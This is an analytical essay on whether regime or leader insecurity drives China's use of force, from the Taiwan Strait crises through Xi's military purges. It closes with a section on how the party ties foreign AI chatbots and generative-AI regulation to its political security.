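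### The case for an external cause

Ross and Fravel both explain the crisis as a response to what Taipei and Washington had done. Fravel argues that China's bargaining power over Taiwan was already weak, which made China very sensitive to any further loss. Democratisation was making unification less likely, and the United States seemed to be encouraging the change. Ross finds that China's leaders agreed that they had to show force.

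Chinese leaders' behaviour over the ten months supports this account. They told Washington exactly what they wanted, suspended their pressure when Clinton agreed to a summit, and timed each later exercise to a vote in Taiwan. In March 1996 they sent a senior diplomat, Liu Huaqiu, to assure the Americans that no attack was coming. A government that needed a crisis for domestic reasons would have had less reason to bargain so hard for concessions that would end the crisis.

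China got some of those concessions. In Shanghai in 1998, Clinton said publicly that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, an assurance earlier presidents had given only in private.

### Jiang, the generals and the succession

The domestic explanation starts with Deng, who was too ill in 1995 to take even a moderate part in decisions and died in February 1997. Jiang had no military career and needed the army's support. Gunness and Saunders list Jiang's weakness against hardliners as one of four causes of the crisis, alongside democratisation, US policy and the dispute over sovereignty. According to press and declassified intelligence reports, Jiang at first preferred a diplomatic response. But Lee's dismissive reply to the January offer had probably embarrassed Jiang, and large groups of protesters, some at Tsinghua University in Beijing, were demanding a tougher line.

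In mid-June 1995 Jiang called an emergency meeting of the party's small policy group on Taiwan. The group normally had one military member, but Scobell reports that three angry officers attended this meeting, including Liu Huaqing and Zhang Zhen, the country's two most senior generals. They wanted harsher action. Until then China had threatened force if Taiwan declared independence or a foreign power intervened, and the generals helped to add "covert independence" to these grounds. Covert independence could include simply stalling talks.

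A declassified US report published by Unredacted (2014) names General Zhang Wannian as the officer "who pushed hardest for strong military pressure against Taiwan". It says that Liu fully backed Zhang but was not always lucid and was easy to manoeuvre. This looks quite different from the united leadership that Ross describes. Ross relied on interviews with Chinese policy advisers, who had good reason to present their leaders as united. The US report does not explain how its source knew about the leaders' positions.

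How the party chose the missile tests suggests that the generals influenced Jiang but did not dictate to him. The army gave a list of options to Jiang, Premier Li Peng, Liu and Zhang Zhen. They took it to the Politburo Standing Committee, which chose the missile tests, though reportedly not unanimously. The army had proposed more aggressive options. Its officers also say they told the civilians frankly what their forces could not do, and everyone involved knew a war would bring heavy losses and probably fail.

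Scobell also doubts that the army was as warlike as it sounded. Its leaders were angriest in the summer of 1995, just after the Cornell speech, but they made their fiercest public threats in early 1996. They had had months to prepare those threats, which therefore look more planned than spontaneous. The army also had its own reasons to sound fierce. It wanted people to forget its role at Tiananmen, and Beijing announced the March missile tests on the day the national legislature opened its annual session, which was a good time to remind politicians of the defence budget. When the army asked to send warships to the disputed Senkaku Islands in late 1996 and early 1997, the foreign ministry vetoed the request.

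The party did not use force in response to the 1992 F-16 sale, the largest arms sale to Taiwan in over a decade, even though its hold on power was in more doubt then than in 1995. It had recently crushed the Tiananmen protests and watched the Soviet Union collapse. If regime insecurity alone led Beijing to use force over Taiwan, force should have been more likely in 1992. By 1995 Deng could no longer restrain the generals, which fits the succession argument, but Beijing had also endured three more years of American and Taiwanese moves, and the evidence cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

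Leader security therefore probably helped shape China's response. Jiang could not easily risk looking soft, whereas a leader with Deng's authority might have settled for cancelled visits and a long diplomatic argument. But Jiang's rivals could press for action only because Lee and Clinton had given them a grievance, and none of the accounts suggests that anyone feared for the party's survival.

### 1999 and 2002

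On 9 July 1999 Lee told German television that Taiwan and China had "a special state-to-state relationship". This went further than anything in the Cornell speech. Within days the State Department restated its one-China policy, and Clinton did the same in a telephone call to Jiang on 18 July. Clinton also postponed a Pentagon delegation's visit to Taiwan to discuss arms sales, and sent separate envoys to Beijing and Taipei.

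On 3 August 2002 Lee's successor, Chen Shui-bian of the DPP, said there was "one country on each side" of the strait. The State Department restated its policy two days later. By 7 August a White House spokesman had said the United States did not support independence, and the deputy secretary of state repeated this position in Beijing at the end of the month.

China did not use force in either case, by Fravel's definition, and he attributes this to the American statements. The contrast with 1995 is real but less sharp than this suggests. Ross records that in 1999 China held extensive exercises in Fujian and repeatedly flew military aircraft across the midline of the strait. *China's Forbearance Has Limits*, a study of Chinese warnings and threats, therefore groups 1999 with 1995–96 as a case of deterrence signalling. The American reassurance may have limited Chinese pressure without preventing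 it.

The United States had also reassured Beijing in 1995, but Clinton's letter that August was private, and his government had just broken its word about the visa. In 1999 and 2002 the provocation came from Taipei alone, so the United States could easily side with Beijing against it, publicly and within days.

Both episodes also count against a purely domestic explanation. In April 1999 about 10,000 followers of the spiritual movement Falun Gong surrounded the leadership compound in Beijing, and the party banned the movement on 22 July, during the quarrel over Lee's interview. Party leaders were plainly worried about control at home, and Lee had given them a popular cause. In 2002 Jiang was three months from handing the party leadership to Hu Jintao. The approaching succession did not produce a crisis this time, though it was far more orderly than the wait for Deng to die.

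### The exercises since 2022

China next fired ballistic missiles into the sea around Taiwan in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Some flew over the island, and China announced exercise zones on every side of it. Large exercises then became regular, and the army began naming them in 2023.

| Exercise | Event just before it | Conditions in China |
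|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taipei | Covid lockdowns, property slump, almost no growth in the second quarter |
| Joint Sword, April 2023 | Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, met Pelosi's successor in California | Recovery after the lockdowns ended |
| Joint Sword-2024A, May 2024 | Inauguration of President Lai Ching-te of the DPP | Property slump, purge of missile-force commanders |
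| Joint Sword-2024B, October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | Property slump, new economic stimulus |
| Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025 | Lai called China a "foreign hostile force" | Property slump, trade conflict with Washington, continuing purge |
| Justice Mission 2025, December 2025 | US arms package for Taiwan of about $11 billion | Property slump, expulsion of nine senior officers |

Domestic trouble preceded nearly all of these exercises, but it does not explain their dates. The property slump has continued since 2021, so it would have preceded an exercise in any month since then. The events in Taiwan and the United States came between a few days and three weeks before the exercises began.

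The stated triggers may not have been the real causes. US politicians often visit Taiwan, and Washington regularly sells it weapons, but Beijing chooses to punish only some of these events with a named exercise. Each exercise also gives the army practice and gets Taiwan used to seeing Chinese ships nearby, so the army may sometimes have prepared the operation first and waited for an occasion.

The best case for a diversionary motive is August 2022. The economy had grown by only 0.4 per cent over the year to June, home buyers in many cities were refusing to pay mortgages on unfinished flats, and Xi Jinping was about to seek a third term at a party congress in October. But Beijing had not arranged Pelosi's trip, and had warned against it for weeks. The White House had approved Lee's visa in 1995, whereas Pelosi made the trip by her own decision as a leader of Congress, and the administration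 said that US policy had not changed. Xi could hardly have ignored the visit even if the economy had been strong, although the approaching congress made a weak response riskier for him personally.

A sharper test came that November, when protests against the lockdowns spread across Chinese cities and some demonstrators called for Xi to step down. It was the most direct public challenge to the party in decades, and Beijing responded mainly by arresting some protesters and, within weeks, dropping the lockdowns. The army held a day of "strike drills" around Taiwan on 25 December, two days after President Joe Biden signed a law authorising military aid to the island, but it described them as a reply to American and Taiwanese provocation.

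The exercises only partly fit Fravel's theory. China's military position in the strait has improved greatly since 1996, so it cannot have been responding to local military decline. But its political position has weakened. Gunness and Saunders point to a stronger separate identity in Taiwan and falling interest in unification. If declining bargaining power explains the exercises, the decline is in China's chance of persuading Taiwan to unify.

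China's intentions in a crisis are also harder to judge now. In 1996 Perry said that attacking Taiwan would be "a dumb thing" to do and that China could not invade. Gunness and Saunders expect later governments to get delayed and ambiguous warning of an attack, because China's forces have improved and an exercise can look much like preparation for one.

### Xi's purges

Xi has removed most of the generals who would plan and command a war. In 2023 the party replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's missiles, and dismissed the defence minister, Li Shangfu. In October 2025 it announced the expulsion of nine senior officers. They included He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Lin Xiangyang, who had led the Eastern Theatre Command, the force opposite Taiwan. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior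 vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left only Xi and the officer responsible for discipline from the seven-member commission chosen in 2022.

The official charges mostly concern corruption and disloyalty. Outsiders cannot tell whether Xi feared a challenge, wanted better commanders or was settling a quarrel between factions. The purges could therefore mean that Xi was insecure, or that he was very secure, since he could dismiss so many generals without visible resistance.

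The case that the purges make an attack less likely is mainly practical. An invasion would require the navy, air force, missile units and army to work together across more than 100 kilometres of sea, and their commanders have not held their posts for long. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear may avoid taking initiative. Xi may also doubt what the remaining generals say about their forces' readiness, especially if corruption has affected the weapons they are responsible for.

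The opposite argument is that Xi may get worse military advice than Jiang did in 1995, when the generals told Jiang what their forces could not do. Zhang Youxia, who had fought against Vietnam, was one of the last senior officers with combat experience. The replacements owe their positions to Xi and have seen what happens to people who lose his trust, so they may hesitate to tell him that an operation would fail.

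History gives some support to the second view. China attacked India three years after Mao had dismissed Peng Dehuai as defence minister, ambushed Soviet troops during the Cultural Revolution and invaded Vietnam with soldiers who had barely practised shooting. Disorder in the army has not stopped China's leaders from fighting when they thought they had to. But those were land operations that Beijing could end when it chose, whereas a failed landing on Taiwan would be very hard to disguise.

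### The slowing economy

Discontent over jobs and house prices might tempt Xi to rally the public around Taiwan, the most popular cause available. The same discontent might also persuade him that foreign governments think China is too weak to respond. Fravel (2023) considers this second danger the serious one.

There is little evidence that a rally would work. Alkon and Logan's 2025 survey found no sign that economic discontent made Chinese people more hawkish. In a December 1995 Beijing poll cited by Scobell, 64 per cent of respondents rated the government good or very good at national defence during the crisis, which looks more encouraging for a nervous leader. But that crisis caused ordinary people almost no hardship. A war would bring sanctions, disrupted trade and casualties, and the party would have to manage these with less money than it had during the boom.

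A weak economy therefore gives Xi reasons both to avoid a war and to react sharply to small provocations. The purges similarly make a planned invasion riskier while new commanders settle in, but a short exercise or a partial blockade is much less demanding. China appointed a new commander of the Eastern Theatre Command in December 2025, and the command carried out Justice Mission a week later. In April 2026, after the removal of Zhang and Liu, Nathan (2026) still called a Chinese invasion or blockade a "constant, if not imminent, risk" in *Zero-Sum*, a review of three books on Taiwan.

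## What the cases show when compared

Three disputes over small islands also belong in the comparison. In the early 1970s the Philippines and South Vietnam occupied eleven of the Spratly Islands in less than three years, while companies searched for oil nearby. China claimed the Spratlys but held none of them, and its navy could not yet operate so far south. It could reach the western Paracel Islands, which China took in January 1974 after South Vietnamese sailors had evicted Chinese fishermen. Fravel doubts that Beijing had planned the battle, because the Chinese ships came from distant ports. In 1988 the navy finally occupied six reefs in the Spratlys and fought Vietnam over one of them. Vietnam, Malaysia and the Philippines had taken fifteen reefs there since 1980.

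The third dispute is over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. When the Japanese government bought three of them in September 2012, China began regular patrols in their waters, allowed anti-Japanese protests in many cities and froze high-level relations for several years.

In the table, "magnified" means that trouble at home made a foreign move look more dangerous.

| Case | Threat at home | Loss or threat abroad | Who was insecure | Outcome | Best-fitting explanation |
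|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea, 1950 | New government, rebels at large | US army near the border | Party | War | Border defence, magnified |
| Jinmen, 1954 | None serious | US–Taiwan treaty talks | Neither | Shelling | Lost bargaining power |
| Jinmen, 1958 | None that Mao saw | US missiles and aid for Taiwan | Neither | Shelling | Lost bargaining power, some mobilisation |
| Himalayan borders, 1960 | Revolt in Tibet | Clashes with India | Party | Concessions | Compromise for help |
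| Mongolia, North Korea, Pakistan, 1962 | Famine | Pressure from India and Taiwan | Party | Concessions | Compromise for quiet borders |
| Taiwan Strait, 1962 | Famine | Nationalist invasion plan | Party | Troops sent, no war | Magnified threat |
| India, 1962 | Famine, recent revolt in Tibet | New Indian posts | Party | War | Lost bargaining power, magnified |
| Zhenbao, 1969 | Cultural Revolution | Soviet build-up | Party | Ambush | Lost bargaining power, perhaps mobilisation |
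| Paracels, 1974 | No known role | Rivals occupying islands | Unclear | Seizure | Lost bargaining power |
| Vietnam, 1979 | Contest between Deng and Hua | Vietnam's alliance with Moscow | Hua more than Deng | War | Rivalry with Moscow |
| Spratlys, 1988 | No known role | Rivals occupying reefs | Unclear | Seizure | Lost bargaining power |
| Soviet Union, Laos, Vietnam, after 1989 | Tiananmen | Western sanctions | Party | Concessions | Compromise for quiet borders and trade |
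| Central Asia, 1990s | Unrest in Xinjiang | None | Party | Concessions | Compromise for help |
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Succession to Deng | Lee's US visit, democratisation | Jiang | Missile tests | Lost bargaining power, plus a weak leader |
| Senkakus, 2012 | Leadership handover | Japan's purchase | Senior leaders | Patrols, protests | Magnified threat |
| Taiwan, since 2022 | Property slump, purges | US and Taiwanese moves | Unclear | Exercises | Response to outside events |

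### Patterns and exceptions

Each time China used force, a foreign government had first done something that Chinese leaders saw as a loss or a threat. China faced serious trouble at home in some of these cases but not in others. It also faced such trouble in every case where it made concessions. In those cases, the neighbour was usually willing to bargain and was not taking land from China.

When the party's rule was in danger, its leaders sometimes fought and sometimes conceded. When only an individual leader was insecure, none of the cases ended in a territorial concession, probably because a neighbouring state can do little to help a leader against rivals inside the party. The evidence about leader security comes from only a few cases, however, and in each of them the leader's weakness better explains the style or size of the response than why there was a response at all.

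Some events do not fit the pattern well. China offered no concessions during the worst of the Cultural Revolution. It also occupied several thousand square kilometres in and around Aksai Chin between 1959 and 1961, while its diplomats were offering compromises on borders along the same mountains. Its attacks on Vietnamese hilltops in the 1980s had more to do with the Soviet Union than with the border. Fravel suspects that China occupied Mischief Reef, also in the Spratlys, in 1994 partly because the navy itself wanted a stronger position there.

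The table also omits most of the cases in which China lost ground and did nothing. In the Spratlys, rivals took reefs for eight years before China acted in 1988, and Vietnam took five more between 1989 and 1991 without a fight. China's weak navy explains much of the delay before 1988. Lost bargaining power may therefore be close to necessary for China to use force over territory, but it is clearly not sufficient.

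### Counting uses of force

Fravel counts sixteen uses of force over territory between 1949 and 2005, in six of China's twenty-three disputes. Five were over Taiwan, four against India, three on the Vietnamese border, two in the Spratlys, one in the Paracels and one on the Soviet border. He includes wars, clashes, raids, blockades and the occupation of land. He generally counts a case only if China sent at least a battalion or its naval equivalent, so that he can be sure the top leaders approved. The missile tests of 1995 and 1996 are a borderline case because nobody fought, but the March 1996 tests effectively blockaded Taiwan's two main ports.

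Six of the sixteen cases began during the periods of unrest that Fravel identified in his work on compromise, if the Cultural Revolution's unrest is taken to end in 1969. Those periods cover about a third of the years in his study, so force was roughly as common in them as at other times. The comparison is crude because it treats the turbulent early 1950s as calm and includes the Taiwan missile tests among the six only because they coincided with unrelated unrest in Xinjiang. But it gives no sign that unrest alone made China much more likely to use force.

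Fravel also found that on land China fought only India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam, the neighbours with enough troops to challenge its hold on disputed ground. The land it seized came to less than 3 per cent of what it has contested since 1949. Leaders who wanted easy victories to show the public would probably have chosen weaker opponents.

Johnston (1998), in *China's Militarized Interstate Dispute Behaviour 1949–1992*, used a broader measure, the Correlates of War project's list of 2,042 disputes worldwide since 1816 in which a state threatened, displayed or used force. Between 1949 and 1992 China was involved in more of these disputes than any other major power except the United States. Its disputes also reached higher levels of violence than average, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Johnston warns that being in many disputes does not make a country the aggressor, since the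 count includes disputes regardless of who started them.

Johnston also tested whether China's disputes followed unrest at home. He compared them with domestic conditions a year earlier, to allow time for leaders to respond with a diversionary dispute. Fravel cites the results as evidence against diversionary war. But the protest data stop in 1982, so they exclude the 1989 Tiananmen protests and everything since.

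### Insecure leaders in other countries

In *Peace through Insecurity*, Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans tested the same idea on 1,505 leaders of 162 countries between 1919 and 1992. The main difficulty was that a leader's troubles may either cause a crisis or result from one, so they used a two-stage statistical model to estimate both effects together.

A higher risk of losing office made leaders less likely to start an international crisis, the opposite of what diversionary theory predicts. A higher risk of crisis also made them more likely to lose office, which would give leaders who are already insecure good reason to avoid crises. Economic growth had two opposing effects. It made leaders safer in office and so more willing to start a crisis, but it also directly made a crisis less likely.

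*Avoiding Diversionary Targets* (Chiozza and Goemans 2004) argues that many earlier tests were flawed because they compared countries, although the theory concerns leaders. Its own data have a different weakness. Each entry describes one leader in one year, so the model cannot include the conditions that mattered most in China's territorial disputes, namely the balance of forces with a particular neighbour and whether the two countries share a border.

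How a leader might lose power also matters. In their later book, *Leaders and International Conflict* (2011), Chiozza and Goemans found that leaders who feared removal by force, which often ends in prison, exile or death, were more likely to start conflicts, while those who expected an ordinary departure were not. Chinese politics has had both kinds of removal. Hua Guofeng kept his freedom and a seat on the Central Committee after losing his posts, whereas the Gang of Four went to prison. The global results therefore do not show how a threatened Chinese leader would behave.

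### The case for diversion in smaller disputes

The political scientist Erin Baggott Carter has produced the main evidence that China's leaders practise diversion. In *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy*, published by Brookings, she coded more than 3,000 interactions between China and the United States from 1990 to 2010 on a daily basis. When the Shanghai stock exchange fell by between 5 and 15 per cent, Beijing became twice as likely to start a dispute with Washington. She estimates that diversion may account for up to 40 per cent of the conflict China initiated with the United States.

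Baggott Carter uses share prices to measure discontent among the elite. In the 1990s the party let loyal officials buy cheap shares in state firms before they were listed, so a falling market hurt powerful people. Only 9 per cent of Chinese households owned listed shares in 2011. In her account, the leader starts a dispute with a foreign power to become more popular with the public, because officials will hesitate to plot against a popular leader. She therefore treats diversion as a response to the leader's insecurity rather than to a threat against the party.

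Two other findings support her interpretation. When shares fell, the *People's Daily* wrote much more warmly about the party's relations with ordinary people. In the month after a dispute, China also conducted four times as much diplomacy with the United States, nearly all of it in private. During a long market fall in 2010, the US ambassador told Washington to expect China to "stomp around and carry a small stick".

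There are other explanations for that year. Early in 2010 the United States announced a large arms sale to Taiwan and President Barack Obama met the Dalai Lama. Either event would have angered Beijing even in a rising market. It is also unclear whether officials blamed the top leader for their losses. An earlier study, *Predicting Chinese Foreign Policy* (Baggott 2014), found that Chinese policy since 1949 responded to urban unemployment, which suggests that public hardship may matter too.

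Her results are hard to reconcile with the claim that China never practises diversion, but they fit most of the case histories. The disputes in her data were mostly public complaints and diplomatic obstruction, and she describes the behaviour as sabre-rattling that Beijing abandoned within months. A leader can gain from such disputes at little risk. Chiozza and Goemans cite research by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues on 588 leaders, in which conflicts short of war helped both democratic and non-democratic leaders stay in office. Fighting a war did not help non-democratic leaders do so.

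There is also some doubt about whether the Chinese public would respond as Baggott Carter expects. She points to surveys in which large majorities supported even an invasion of the Senkakus. But the experiment by Alkon and Logan found no link between domestic discontent and foreign policy views. It did affect participants strongly in other ways, so they had not ignored the material. Chinese opinion may be hawkish in good times and bad. In Russia, by contrast, *Diversionary Escalation*, the paper by Wright, Sonin and colleagues on eastern Ukraine, found that hostile coverage of Ukraine increased along with opposition protests at home.

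### Fravel's case against diversionary war

Fravel's 2023 article covers wars and violent crises, and most of its evidence comes from times when China had a reason to distract the public but did not use force to do so. After Tiananmen, Deng told his colleagues to be "calm, calm, and more calm" abroad, and China normalised relations with Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam. The Shanghai index fell by almost 45 per cent between June 2015 and February 2016, but China did not start a violent crisis. When protests against the Covid lockdowns broke out in November 2022, the police used mobile phone data to find the participants, and the protests ended within days.

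Fravel also argues that a leader would struggle to find a suitable target. China could easily defeat the Philippines at Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef where Manila keeps an old naval ship, but beating such a weak opponent would not impress the public. A war over Taiwan would matter far more to them, but China might lose.

He accepts that the 1969 Zhenbao ambush is perhaps the one case that could count as diversionary. But he objects that Mao would have done better to act in 1967, when Mao was ordering the army to stop violence in many provinces. This objection is not strong, because the party congress that Mao supposedly wanted to unite was in 1969. The earlier date of the military preparations is better evidence against diversion.

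Turkey's invasion of Cyprus, one of the two cases in Fravel's 2010 critique, also had an obvious foreign cause. The military government in Athens ordered a coup that put a supporter of union with Greece in charge of the island, and Turkish troops landed within a week of it. China's wars often followed equally obvious foreign provocations.

Fravel stresses an old Chinese phrase, *neiyou waihuan*, meaning trouble within and aggression from without, rather than diversion. The phrase recalls the nineteenth century, when foreign powers took land and privileges from a Qing dynasty weakened by rebellion. Leaders who learned this history tend to suspect that any foreign move during a crisis at home is meant to exploit it. Fravel applies this to the Senkaku dispute. The Japanese government bought the islands largely to stop Tokyo's nationalist governor from buying them, but it did so just before the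 party's handover of power from Hu Jintao to Xi Jinping, and Fravel thinks Beijing saw the purchase as an attempt to exploit the transition. If Fravel is right about Beijing's view, China punished Japan for an intention Japan probably did not have.

### Whether a slowing China is more dangerous

Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, in *China Is a Declining Power—and That's the Problem* (2021), expect more aggression from a China in difficulty. They argue that the danger of war is greatest when a country's relative power is at its peak and about to fade, as with Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941. They reject the common view that wars break out when a rising power overtakes an established one.

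*The Peril of Peaking Powers* (Beckley 2023) examined every great power in the past 150 years whose rapid growth gave way to a long slowdown. Growth had given these countries the means to expand, and the slowdown gave them a motive to try to revive their rise. In Beckley's words, none of them "mellowed out", and most cracked down on dissent. When he wrote *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, China's growth rate had halved over a decade, and he thought the country was already following the same path.

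Fravel replies to Brands and Beckley by name but answers only part of their argument. Foreign Policy noted in February 2024 that observers worry both that a peaking China might fight to distract its people and that it might fight "to lock in gains while it still can". Fravel presents strong evidence against the first motive. The second is a kind of preventive war, which fits his own theory that leaders fight when they expect to be weaker later.

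Fravel and Beckley disagree over what starts the conflict. Fravel expects China to react to something a rival does in a particular dispute. Beckley thinks a general economic slowdown can be enough, even if no rival does anything new. The record since 1949 favours Fravel. During the famine, when the economy was far worse than it is now, China made generous settlements with most of its neighbours and fought only the one that was advancing. But China was poor then, and Beckley's theory is about states that growth has made powerful. China has been in that position only since about 2010, so its earlier history is a weak test of his theory.

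China's conduct since then partly fits both accounts. It has built military bases on reefs in the Spratlys, fought Indian troops in a 2020 clash in the Galwan Valley that killed at least 24 people, and held military exercises around Taiwan. It has not started a war. Economic growth slowed during those years, but the Chinese navy also became much stronger and Xi took power. Either of those two changes could have made policy more assertive.

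Christensen's chapter *Windows and War* (2006) takes a position between Fravel's and Beckley's. According to *What Will Drive China to War?*, another essay by Brands and Beckley, Christensen holds that the party goes to war when it sees a new threat emerging on its territory or borders, or an opportunity closing. He agrees with Fravel that China fights because it expects its position to get worse, but like Beckley he looks at the country's overall position rather than at a single dispute. Fravel points out this difference while acknowledging how much the chapter influenced him.

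Christensen's wider view helps explain the wars that Fravel's theory does not cover. Peng Dehuai told his troops in 1950 that the Americans would only be better armed in a few years, and in 1979 Deng was thinking more about Soviet power across Asia than about the Vietnamese border. The disadvantage of Christensen's view is that a large country nearly always has some window opening or closing. Fravel rejects a simpler version, in which China attacks when a rival is distracted, noting that China did not become more aggressive towards Taiwan when the Americans were fighting in Iraq.

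If Christensen is right, a slowdown is dangerous mainly when leaders believe force could improve their prospects. An interview in Tufts Now (2026) describes China's economy as brittle because it depends on imported oil and foreign markets, and a war would put both at risk. That seems a good reason for caution, although Japan also depended on imported oil in 1941 and went to war after the United States cut off the supply.

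These disagreements affect what other governments should do. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Closing Window* (2025) warns that Beijing could gamble on a crisis to preserve the party's legitimacy. It recommends that other states combine deterrence and steady pressure with ways for China to back down. If Fravel is right, that pressure could convince Chinese leaders that foreigners are exploiting their weakness.

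### Poor advice and nationalist protest

Insecurity can also make war more likely even when nobody wants one. In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), the political scientist Tyler Jost argues that leaders face a choice between good advice and personal safety. Officials give the best advice when their agencies share information and can challenge one another in front of the leader. But officials who are well informed and work together are also better able to resist or punish that leader. Leaders who fear this keep the agencies weak or separate, which makes them more likely to misjudge their opponents.

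Poor advice could explain some of what went wrong in 1969. Mao had purged much of the government, the foreign ministry was barely recovering, and he does not seem to have expected the ambush to bring threats against China's nuclear sites. In 1995, Jiang was a weaker leader, but his generals told him frankly what the army could not do, and he chose a limited show of force. By this reasoning, a leader who has crushed all opposition may be more dangerous in a crisis than one who has to listen to rivals. Good advice does not guarantee peace, though. In 1950, Mao heard every serious argument against fighting the United States and overruled them.

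The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argues in *Powerful Patriots* (2014) that the party allows some nationalist protests and stops others partly to send messages abroad. Anti-foreign crowds can turn against the party, and dispersing them can make it look unpatriotic. Allowing a protest therefore shows a foreign government that backing down would hurt the party at home, while stopping one shows that Beijing wants to ease tensions. The party let crowds attack US diplomatic buildings after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, but it prevented protests when a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001.

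In Weiss's account, the party's fear of its own people makes it believable that protests limit what Beijing can do, so some regime insecurity can help China in a dispute. Allowing protests also creates a risk, because it makes it harder for the government to compromise. The tactic may work less well now that the police can break up a protest within days, since foreign governments have less reason to think the crowds limit Beijing's choices.

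Weiss is also sceptical about diversionary war. In *Don't Panic About Taiwan* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), she writes that Chinese leaders in difficulty have sometimes resorted to harsh words and sabre-rattling but have rarely launched military operations. Baggott Carter found a similar pattern but explains it differently.

### Limits of the evidence

Sixteen episodes, several of them connected, cannot support precise estimates. The choice of episodes also matters. Johnston criticised Gerald Segal's *Defending China* for examining only crises in which China used force, because such a study cannot show how those crises differed from ones in which it did not. Fravel avoids this problem by including disputes that stayed peaceful, but he chose which periods counted as unrest and which foreign moves counted as a loss, and another scholar might classify them differently.

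The sources are also biased against showing diversion. Memoirs and official histories approved by party publishers are unlikely to claim that Mao or Deng started a war for selfish reasons, so the absence of such claims is weaker evidence against diversion than it would be in an open archive. Russian archives changed the accepted view of how Mao answered Stalin in October 1950, but historians have no comparable records for the decisions of 1995, 2012 or 2022.

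Threats at home and abroad also tend to occur together, and one often causes the other. The revolt in Tibet sent refugees and rebels towards India, which worsened the border dispute, and the famine encouraged Chiang Kai-shek to plan an invasion. Even detailed evidence from such cases cannot show what the leaders would have done if they had faced only one of the threats. The years after 1989, when the party was in danger but the country was becoming safer, come closest to separating the two kinds of threat. China's leaders made concessions then, although they might have acted differently if a rival had been growing stronger relative to China.

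## How the party connects advanced AI with its own rule

In most of the cases since 1949, China's leaders reacted to something they could see, such as an army near the border or a new post on a mountain ridge. A US lead in AGI would be harder to observe, so their reaction would depend heavily on what they believed it meant. Official doctrine gives some indication of what they might believe, because it shows which dangers the party ranks highest and where it places AI among them.

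### Political security comes first

Xi Jinping set out what Chinese officials call the comprehensive, or holistic, approach to national security on 15 April 2014, at the first full meeting of the Central Commission for National Security, a new party body that he chairs. According to *China's National Security in the New Era* (2025), a government white paper, it was the first strategic theory in the People's Republic's history to become the guiding principle of national security work. The white paper lists twenty fields that the approach covers, including territory, food, the deep sea, data and AI.

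Political security, meaning the safety of party rule and the socialist system, ranks above the other nineteen fields of security. The government calls it the "lifeline" of national security. In the translation used in the Jamestown Foundation's *White Paper Offers Chinese Wisdom at the Crossroads of History*, it is the "root" of security as a whole. Officials must plan security in every other field with political stability in mind and keep "nonpolitical risks" from turning into political ones. Under this instruction, a bank failure or a new technology can count as a danger to the party before it has any political effect.

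The doctrine ties the country's security to the party's rule. The government describes the party, the people and the country as "an inseparable whole", and warns that China would fall apart without political security. Its list of core interests puts state power ahead of sovereignty and territory. Officials who accept this need not decide whether a rival threatens China or the party, and outsiders cannot tell from the official wording which threat worries officials more.

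The white paper is better evidence of the party's priorities than of its conduct. The government claims in it that the People's Republic has never started a war or conflict, which is hard to reconcile with the ambush on Zhenbao Island or the invasion of Vietnam. In the Chinese text, the government also admits that other countries still control some key technologies and that the economic recovery is not yet secure. The official English translation omits both admissions.

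### Peaceful evolution and colour revolution

The party's fear of foreign ideas is much older than Xi's doctrine. In the 1950s John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, spoke of hoping for peaceful change inside communist countries. Mao circulated some of Dulles's speeches to colleagues in November 1959 and warned that Washington wanted to corrupt the revolution from within. The party calls this "peaceful evolution", the slow replacement of Communist rule through Western ideas, trade and contacts. After the Tiananmen protests, Deng Xiaoping said the West was fighting a world war without gun smoke to bring about peaceful evolution.

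A colour revolution is faster. Mass protests after disputed elections brought new leaders to power in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005, and Chinese officials blamed foreign governments and the organisations they funded. In the white paper, the government still accuses Western forces of trying to "Westernize and divide" China by promoting democracy and human rights, and promises to combat attempts to incite colour revolutions and "street politics".

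In both theories, Chinese citizens do the damage by acting on ideas from foreigners. This lets party leaders explain discontent without blaming their own rule, much as Mao blamed Nehru for the revolt in Tibet. It also makes them watch anything that carries foreign ideas into the country. For decades that meant broadcasters, churches and universities, but it later came to include the internet and, since late 2022, chatbots.

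### Foreign AI that spreads ideas

The US company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It did not offer the service in mainland China, but people there found ways around the restriction. *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative*, an article in the newsletter Pekingnology, cites a Nikkei Asia report that regulators told Tencent, Alibaba and other large companies not to give users access to ChatGPT. The article adds that many Chinese observers were enthusiastic about the technology and would have preferred a successful Chinese version.

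Jinghan Zeng, a political scientist at City University of Hong Kong, finds in *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025) that the chatbot's success caused alarm in China about ideological and regime security, and about losing ground to the United States in technology and strategy. The government responded by regulating generative AI to keep order at home while pushing to improve China's own technology. When the Chinese company DeepSeek produced strong models, Americans became anxious in turn. Zeng treats this as a security dilemma, in which each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

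Chinese academics expressed alarm about both political security and national power. *Political and Social Dynamics, Risks, and Prevention of ChatGPT*, published in a Shenzhen University journal, warned that foreign "digital technology hegemony" could affect political security and that ideological security faced "penetration risks". In *A Reshaped World?*, scholars at Huaqiao University gave more attention to national power. They expected leadership in AI to influence who sets technical standards, whose productivity grows and who controls information.

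The government's rules on generative AI are stronger evidence of the party's thinking than what professors say, because professors do not make policy and have good reason to repeat the party's vocabulary. In July 2023 seven agencies issued interim measures, which took effect that August. Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values", and their systems must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment. The measures also let regulators block foreign services that break the rules.

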